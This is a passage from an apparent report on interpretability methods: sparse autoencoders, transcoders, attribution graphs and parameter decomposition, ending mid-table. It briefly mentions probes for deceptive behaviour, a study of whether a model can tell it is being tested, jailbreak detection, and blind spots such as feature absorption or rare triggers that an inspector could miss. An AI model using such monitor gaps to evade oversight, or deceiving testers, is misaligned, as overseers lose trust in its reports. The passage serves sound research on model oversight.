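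Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, illustrate the idea with an image-recognition network. They gave it pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures was close to the activations for the third, whereas adding their pixels produces a blurry double exposure. In ten further examples, agreement was well above a baseline for the activations but not for the pixels. The paper also argues mathematically that networks trained to classify should represent the variables behind their data linearly if every variable matters to the task. A few image examples and a theorem about classifiers are modest support for a claim about language models, but researchers have also found usable directions for many specific concepts in language models by training probes.

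### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model they are studying, without changing that model. It has a dictionary of directions, usually many times more than the number of entries in an activation vector x, and learns to rebuild each x from only a few of them.

First, an encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

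fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, and cᵢ is an offset. Most strengths come out as zero, so the list of strengths is called a sparse code. Then a decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds the results to get the reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

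The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. They work out what an entry means after training, from the texts on which it is active. Many papers call the entries "features", but researchers disagree about whether the entries match features of the model.

Suppose x has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, pointing 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder's weights are the same numbers, with an offset of −0.05, and λ is 0.1. The input is (−1, 1.73), which points the same way as entry 2 and is twice as long.

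| Entry | wᵢ · x | After the offset | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −1.05 | 0 |

The decoder returns 1.95 × (−0.5, 0.87), or about (−0.98, 1.69). The squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.195, for a total loss of 0.1975.

Reconstruction error alone could not have selected this code, because the three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 or 5, 7 and 5 also rebuild the input perfectly. The penalty rules these out. It is 0.5 for strengths of 1, 3 and 1, but only 0.2 for 0, 2 and 0. But the penalty also biases the strengths downward. A strength of 1.95 has a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 2, so the SAE learns to understate every feature it finds. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only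 a fixed number of the largest strengths for each input.

### What Anthropic found in 2023 and 2024

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that has neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of the model's activations and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

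Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 162 neurons and dictionary entries for interpretability without knowing which were which. He looked at examples across the full range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing if you see only their strongest responses. The median score was 12 for dictionary entries and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

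One entry responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this entry is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Turning off the entry makes the model worse at predicting Arabic. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, and the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token. Some entries represented quite abstract things. One responded to mistakes in computer code, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Another responded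 to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Forcing this entry to a high value made the model describe itself as the bridge.

The team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each text that activated an entry fitted the entry's description. For four entries chosen because they were easy to describe, the texts with strong activations all fitted well. Texts with weaker activations fitted less well. The bridge entry, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. This test measures whether the concept is present when the entry is active. The team found it much harder to measure whether the entry is active whenever the concept is present. An inspector using the entry as an alarm needs this second measurement at least as much as the first.

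The dictionaries were also far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million entries were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left around 12 million live entries, so Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in this model includes the dead ones. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

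### How the sparsity penalty splits and absorbs features

Researchers often find that a broad entry in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they call feature splitting. Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. In the one-layer model, Base64 text had one entry in a dictionary of 512, three in one of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384.

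The sparsity penalty encourages the dictionary to have entries for combinations of concepts rather than for each concept. Suppose every text about San Francisco is about either its bridge or its earthquakes. The activations then contain a "San Francisco" direction plus a "bridge" or an "earthquake" direction, each with strength 1 and all at right angles. If the dictionary has a separate entry for each of the three concepts, every text activates two entries, and the penalty is 2λ. If it instead has one entry for "San Francisco bridge" and another for "San Francisco earthquake", every text activates only one. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length √2, so that entry has strength √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the second has the lower loss, even though it has no separate entry for San Francisco.

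Splitting matters little to someone who only wants to read a network, since "San Francisco bridge" is still a usable label. But it makes the parts depend on the size of the dictionary, and the method doesn't determine which size is right. The parts also vary with the random numbers used to start the SAE's training. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation. It would be perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible but would explain nothing.

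When narrow entries cover only some cases of a broad concept, the same saving has a worse effect. The broad entry remains, but it does not activate on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, represents the first letter of a word, a property anyone can check. One dictionary had an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S" and identified such words fairly well, but it did not activate on the word "short".

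The information had moved into a different entry, one for the word "short". This entry pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main entry did, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers silenced it, the model became much worse at giving the word's first letter. Silencing it no longer mattered when they had first removed only its "starts with S" component.

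Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four features, all at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", and changed nothing else. The entry for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the entry for feature 1 combined both directions. The SAE learned incorrect features even though the linear representation hypothesis was true of the toy model by construction.

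Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it, and larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. This is a serious problem for oversight because concepts like deception also have special cases. An entry that looks like a general deception detector could fail to activate on forged invoices if those have their own entry. Checking the examples on which the general entry does activate would never reveal the gap, because they would all look right.

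### The part no entry explains

Sonnet's dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers call the unexplained part dark matter. Gao and colleagues found that the error shrinks towards a level above zero as dictionaries grow, which suggests that larger dictionaries alone won't eliminate it.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined SAE errors in models from Google's Gemma 2 family and Meta's Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's error from the original activations. It predicted about half of the error on average, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Random noise could not be predicted this way, so SAEs systematically miss whole groups of directions. Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

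The predictable part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, as one would expect if it contains features the SAE has not yet learned. The unpredictable part stays roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models, even when the dictionary becomes many times larger. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this part, the reconstructions were poorer and the dictionary entries were harder to interpret. Leaving it out still worsens the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

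Nobody has established what the remainder is. It could include features that are not single directions, or errors that the SAE's encoder introduces. Either way, someone vouching for a model would have to account for a part of its activations that has no dictionary entries to inspect.

### Running the model on its own reconstruction

Engineers can test a dictionary more directly by replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model on it. If the dictionary captures the information the later layers use, the model's predictions should hardly change.

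Researchers usually report how much of the loss the reconstruction recovers, on a scale where keeping the original activations counts as 100% and replacing them with zeros counts as 0%. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with 4,096 entries and 94.5% with their largest dictionary. Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% with a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. But with that reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss was as high as that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

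The two results are compatible because replacing the residual stream with zeros raises a model's loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 normally, 12 with zeros and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%. But developers may need several times as much compute to lower a model's loss from 2.18 to 2, and the model gains many of its more difficult skills as its loss falls. A safety inspector is likely to care about those skills, and a dictionary that loses them describes a weaker model than the one in use.

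### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

All of these tests assume that the entries come from what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) tested this assumption in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of open language models from the Pythia family, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers of the same average and spread. Then they trained SAEs on both the original and the randomized models.

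For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 entries. Given a description and some passages with marked words, it then judged whether the marked words were the ones that activated the entry. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and several standard measures of reconstruction quality were also similar. The two versions differed more in small models. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced each word with new random numbers every time it occurred, and scores fell almost to chance.

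The control helps explain how a random network can do so well. Even with random weights, a network turns the word "nature" into similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can give the word its own entry. "The word *nature*" then describes that entry very well, although the network has learned nothing about nature. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words. In trained networks, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features, but the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

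Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove an SAE has found something the model learned, and they want researchers to routinely run the same tests on random networks. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 and also got many single-word entries from random weights, but they could make little sense of the other entries and decided that training creates much richer structure. They also had evidence for the trained model that couldn't come from a random network, such as the drop in Arabic predictions when they silenced the Arabic entry. A random-network baseline would be just as useful for descriptions of neurons, including Goodfire's, whose 95% accuracy with a judge model is a similar kind of score.

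### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on trying to use SAEs for a practical task. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks attached. To make this harder, they added innocent prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

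The team expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. A plain probe uses every activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A detector that uses only a few meaningful dictionary entries should pick up fewer of them.

Instead, a plain linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best single entry could not properly separate the training prompts. Detectors with around 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

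The team also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so the SAE had lost some of the information the detector needed. It's less clear why the entries themselves did poorly. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions.

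Results on other tasks were mostly similar. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE-based probes with simple alternatives on many datasets and found no consistent advantage for SAEs. Smith and colleagues also mention a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which plain probes beat SAEs at detecting deceptive behaviour. A group at Anthropic, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

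This evidence suggests that a plain probe is the better choice for an overseer who knows what to look for and has labelled examples, and it also takes fewer resources. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. In the DeepMind team's data, one of the dictionary entries that best separated harmless prompts from harmful ones turned out to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the plain probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also catch such mistakes.

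### Features that are shapes

A dictionary gives each entry one direction, which suits a feature that varies only in strength. Some features have more structure. In earlier work, Engels and others found features arranged in circles in the language models Mistral and Llama. The days of the week are the best-known example.

On such a circle, each day is about 51.4 degrees past the previous one. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is at about 206. A model can compute the day three days after Friday by turning another 154 degrees, which reaches 360 degrees, or Monday. The circle takes up only two dimensions, and the step from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule.

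An SAE might represent this circle with seven entries, one for each day. Each entry would have a clear label and pass the usual tests, but the list would leave out the order of the days and the fact that Sunday is next to Monday. The dictionary also could not represent "three days later" as a direction. Going from Monday to Thursday changes the two coordinates by (−1.90, 0.43), while going from Friday to Monday changes them by (1.90, 0.43), so the same calculation moves the first coordinate in opposite directions. Someone who wanted to edit how the model counts days would have to find the circle, because changing a single entry would not be enough.

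Circles weaken the idea of linear representation without refuting it. The days still lie within a flat two-dimensional subspace, so a researcher could treat that subspace as one part of the network and look for others like it. Engels and colleagues also cite other researchers who found layered, onion-like features in small recurrent networks trained on artificial data. Those features don't fit inside any such subspace, and no one knows how much of a large language model's dark matter consists of shapes like these.

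### Dictionary methods in 2026

The people who reported these failures have mostly not given up on the idea. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, which reports negative results, says it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions, but that this is different from believing today's SAEs are great. Some of the faults may be fixable. Smith and colleagues single out Matryoshka SAEs for making substantial progress on absorption. These train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. A small dictionary has to work without the narrow entries, so broad concepts keep entries of their own.

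In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to understand a model completely and now judges its methods by measurable progress on safety-related tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, in which a simple intervention on the activations worked better than more complex methods. The neuron results of 2026 then weakened the original reason for building dictionaries. If MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries, as Arora and colleagues found, researchers can study the neurons without training a second network or leaving part of the activations unexplained. Dictionaries still have a purpose in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

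Researchers still use SAEs mainly to explore. They look through the active entries when a model behaves strangely, search for hidden problems when auditing a model, and check datasets for accidental patterns like the question marks. SAEs' faults matter less for exploration, because an entry only has to suggest an idea that someone can test another way. For instance, if an entry suggests that a model is tracking something unexpected, a researcher can collect examples and train a plain probe to detect it. A related tool, the transcoder, applies the same dictionary idea to what a layer computes and is useful for tracing circuits.

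## Tracing how parts combine into circuits

Suppose a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its features for Dallas, for Texas and for state capitals are all active. The model may have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. Or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, with the Texas features active but unused. The same features are active in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to find out which features influence which others.

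SAEs are hard to use for tracing circuits because each one describes the activations at a single place in the network. MLPs usually sit between two such places, and their nonlinear neurons make the effect of one feature on another depend on whatever else is active. Transcoders avoid this problem by describing what an MLP does instead of its inputs or outputs.

### Building a model that researchers can trace

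A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, x:

MLP(x) ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The transcoder computes each strength fᵢ from x, and dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the residual stream. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

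A year later, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented Anthropic's version of the method, which uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent that feature once. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1.

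Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on its own experiment's prompts for a model with 0.6 billion weights, so agreement depends heavily on the model and the text.

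A replacement model that gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement separately for each prompt. They record how much each position in the text attended to every earlier one in the original model, and hold those proportions and the rescaling factors fixed. At every layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The adjusted model matches the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on that prompt, because the error terms come from that one run.

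With attention and rescaling fixed, features influence each other only by multiplication and addition:

influence of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and connects to a "Texas" feature with a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2.0 to the "Texas" feature's input. A "state" feature contributes 0.6 and an error term 0.4, for a total of 3.0. "Dallas" supplies two-thirds of that total, and by this arithmetic, silencing it should reduce the total to 1.0.

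Software repeats this calculation for every pair of active features and draws the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows are the influences between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes nodes and arrows that have little effect on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

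### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When they gave it the prompt about Dallas, the graph contained these steps:

1. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
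3. Both groups activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of "Austin".

The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". Haiku thus seems to combine a two-step inference with a memorised shortcut.

The team tested these steps by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they inserted these into the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento".

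The swap is good evidence that the model uses the Texas step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the answer Sacramento. The team also chose its feature groups before seeing the results of the interventions. But the interventions were strong, setting features to a negative multiple of their normal strength instead of zero. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually change several features at once and report the choice of layers with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that one group of features influences another, but they only weakly check the sizes of the arrows. Editing the model's knowledge of Dallas would also require dealing with the shortcut.

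### How much the graphs leave out

The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those, the published accounts cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The error terms are one reason. The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this matters to a graph. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error term. They give these scores for one example graph, built with each kind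 of transcoder:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In the cross-layer graph, about 39% of the influence on the output starts from error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation. The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors compound along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of a two-step path and 51% of a three-step one. Cross-layer transcoders help mainly by making the paths shorter. More recent designs have brought modest gains. In a test on 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 over a per-layer design with the same number of active features.

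Errors also concentrate on unusual inputs, which is bad for oversight. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace how it had recognised the request.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information attention moved but not why. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step depends on attention. The team had to investigate further to find features that seem to mark the correct option.

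Graphs also omit inactive features, although their inactivity may be what matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer about a name it only half recognises, an investigator needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Those features appear in the graph only if the investigator already suspects they matter and adds them by hand.

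### The same outputs by a different method

A transcoder could predict every MLP output correctly and still be misleading about how the MLP works, if it computes those outputs differently. Researchers call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanisms as the original.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example of the failure. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, which it computes separately with two neurons for each number:

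|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly this method. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single list, three 1s followed by zeros. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this list and produced the whole answer at once. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active feature is penalised less than three. The original model has no such feature and computes the answer for this list the same way as for any other.

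The difference matters when someone intervenes. If the first number in the list falls from 1 to 0.5, only the first output of the original model changes. But the memorised feature, taken on its own, weakens as a whole, which lowers all three outputs. In this example, Olah could mostly remove the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to match how the original model's outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, though he describes the work as very preliminary.

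Cross-layer transcoders have a related weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used a toy model with a known multi-step circuit. The transcoder could rewrite this circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same behaviour. The sparsity penalty again helps explain this. One feature that writes to two layers incurs a smaller penalty than a separate feature for each, just as one SAE entry for "San Francisco bridge" incurred a smaller penalty than two separate entries. The transcoder can therefore reduce its penalty by letting an early feature produce a later result directly, skipping the step between them.

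This could make a model that reasons in steps look like one that has memorised its answers, so a step missing from a cross-layer graph is poor evidence that the model skips it. It doesn't undermine the Dallas result, where the intermediate step appeared in the graph and passed a test in the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness in their 18-layer model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of silencing the first feature. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Larger dictionaries did not help, and they made errors in the size of the effects worse.

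*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a laboratory animal that stands in for another species. A graph directly explains the replacement model, and matching outputs don't establish whether the explanation also holds for the original model. Interventions on the original are better evidence, but only for the connections that researchers have tested.

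### Tracing circuits in neurons

If neurons are usable parts, researchers can trace a circuit through the original model and do without a stand-in for its MLPs. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a standard benchmark on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They chose the most influential neurons from 300 pairs of sentences per task, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs by replacing all other neurons' activations with their averages. The score is

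faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each term is the strength of the model's preference for the right verb, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with the circuit and 0 with nothing, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them nearly eliminated the model's ability to choose the verb. Circuits made of SAE features needed about as many parts. Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient. Arora and colleagues say this is because those studies used a noisier way of estimating each part's influence and used the MLP's output, where the neurons have already been mixed together. Using the output makes circuits about 100 times larger.

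This result conflicts with Anthropic's comparison, in which transcoders clearly beat neurons. In that comparison, Ameisen and colleagues had simply discarded neurons below an activation threshold, and Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the same tracing algorithm on both neurons and cross-layer features. But their own comparison was with SAEs, so it doesn't settle whether neurons match cross-layer transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which is another reason to doubt that the two approaches are so different.

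Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on the version of Llama trained for chat. Their algorithm found 257 influential neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, and suppressing the "Texas" neurons again made the model name other state capitals. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Finding similar steps in a different model, using neurons instead of transcoder features, makes it less likely that the steps were artifacts of Anthropic's transcoder.

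Using neurons removes the reconstruction errors from the MLPs, but Arora and colleagues still hold attention fixed when they estimate influences. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Dictionaries have had the same difficulty. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits that people interpreted in earlier dictionary-based work had a faithfulness of only 0.21 and were smaller than the ones that scored well.

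### From one prompt to a whole model

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, but a regulator wants to know how a model behaves in general. Combining many graphs doesn't show this, because their parts change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say *during*" feature, but no feature was active on all twelve.

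Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for openly released models, and several groups spent 2026 looking for patterns across prompts:

- *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps a fact the same, varies the wording, and discards features whose activity rises for some wordings and falls for others.
- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt, sorts the circuits into families and picks a representative for each.
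- *ADAG* (2026), by Arora and the same co-authors, automates the tracing, grouping and labelling of neurons, and applies it to the whole set of state-capital questions.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) offers some evidence that such patterns exist. It compared graphs from 100 prompts for each of several concepts, including toxicity and sentiment. The graphs differed at the edges, but the features that best predicted a probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Even a feature 21 times as common as a random one could still be missing from most graphs, for example if the random feature appears in only 1% of them. All of this work starts from chosen prompts or a chosen concept, so it can't show what the model does elsewhere.

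A more direct method is to study the fixed weights between transcoder features, without reference to any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to understand. Millions of features share the residual stream, so a large weight can connect two features that are never active together. Such a weight has no effect on what the model does. The fixed weights also leave out influences that pass through attention.

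The approach worked best for addition, where the team could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On 36 + 59, Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths, then combines them. When the team suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95 with high confidence, getting only the last digit wrong. When the team restricted the weights to features that are active on such sums, it found the same kind of structure across the whole set of problems, and most of the connections made sense.

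Few behaviours have a complete list of possible inputs, so for language in general the team instead adjusts each weight by how strongly the two features are active together in a sample of text. This removes many meaningless connections, but it can also hide important ones. A connection from a rare trigger to a common behaviour would score close to zero, or exactly zero if the trigger never occurred in the sample. An inspector who relied on the adjusted weights could miss such a connection, which is like a line in the bank's program that runs only on 29 February.

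## Splitting the weights themselves

A network's weights determine its computations, and its activations are the results. To change a model permanently, an engineer also has to change its weights. SAEs and transcoders help little with this, because each describes the model through a separate network with its own weights. Goodfire, whose researchers work on this problem, compares activations to a model's thoughts and weights to its code, and points out that reading the thoughts does not immediately explain the computations behind them.

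Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Adding up any subset of the pieces gives a set of weights that the original architecture can run, so researchers can test claims about the pieces on the model itself instead of on a substitute model. The method also works on any weight matrix, including those in attention layers, which transcoders don't cover.

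### From full-size pieces to single directions

In January 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which aims to split a network's weights into pieces that are as simple as possible, with as few as possible in use on any one input. Lee Sharkey, a member of the team, described this as a sort of "model unmerging" in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Each piece was a full set of weights, so a hundred pieces took up as much memory as a hundred copies of the model.

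*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* followed in June 2025. It used much smaller pieces and identified which ones mattered by removing random amounts of the others and checking that the output stayed the same. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it.

These methods could recover known mechanisms in toy models, but a weakness appeared in language models. Random removals did little harm, yet an optimiser that searched for harmful removals could make the predictions worse than random guessing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), by Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and colleagues, makes that search part of the training and calls the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

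### How VPD splits a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind apart from zero. Given an input x, it measures how far x points along the direction v and adds that much of the direction u to the output:

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u

If x has no component along v, the piece adds nothing to the output. The remainder Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces, so the pieces and Δ always add up to exactly the original matrix. Training pushes Δ towards zero. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which lets VPD separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

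A second network, trained alongside the pieces, gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. The importance limits how much of the piece a test may remove. The fraction that stays is

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole. A piece with an importance of 0 can stay in any proportion, and so can Δ. Whatever the values of r, the model should give nearly the same output as before.

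Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Changes in the output when an optimiser picks r to do the most damage |
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | Changes in the output when r is random |
| Importance minimality | 0.0002 | Giving many pieces a high importance on the same input |
| Frequency minimality | 0.0001 | Pieces that are important on many inputs |
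| Remainder | 10,000,000 | The size of Δ |

The frequency term discourages a single rank-one piece from doing two unrelated jobs. For a piece that is important at n positions in a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). If one piece does two jobs at four positions each, the penalty is proportional to 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4, compared with 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6, for two separate pieces. The importance term would be the same either way, so only the frequency term favors the split.

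### Looking for the most damaging removal

Suppose one number in the output should be 1. Piece A contributes +4, piece B contributes −4, and everything else contributes 1. A researcher who gives both pieces an importance of zero could test that rating in several ways:

| Test | Output | Error |
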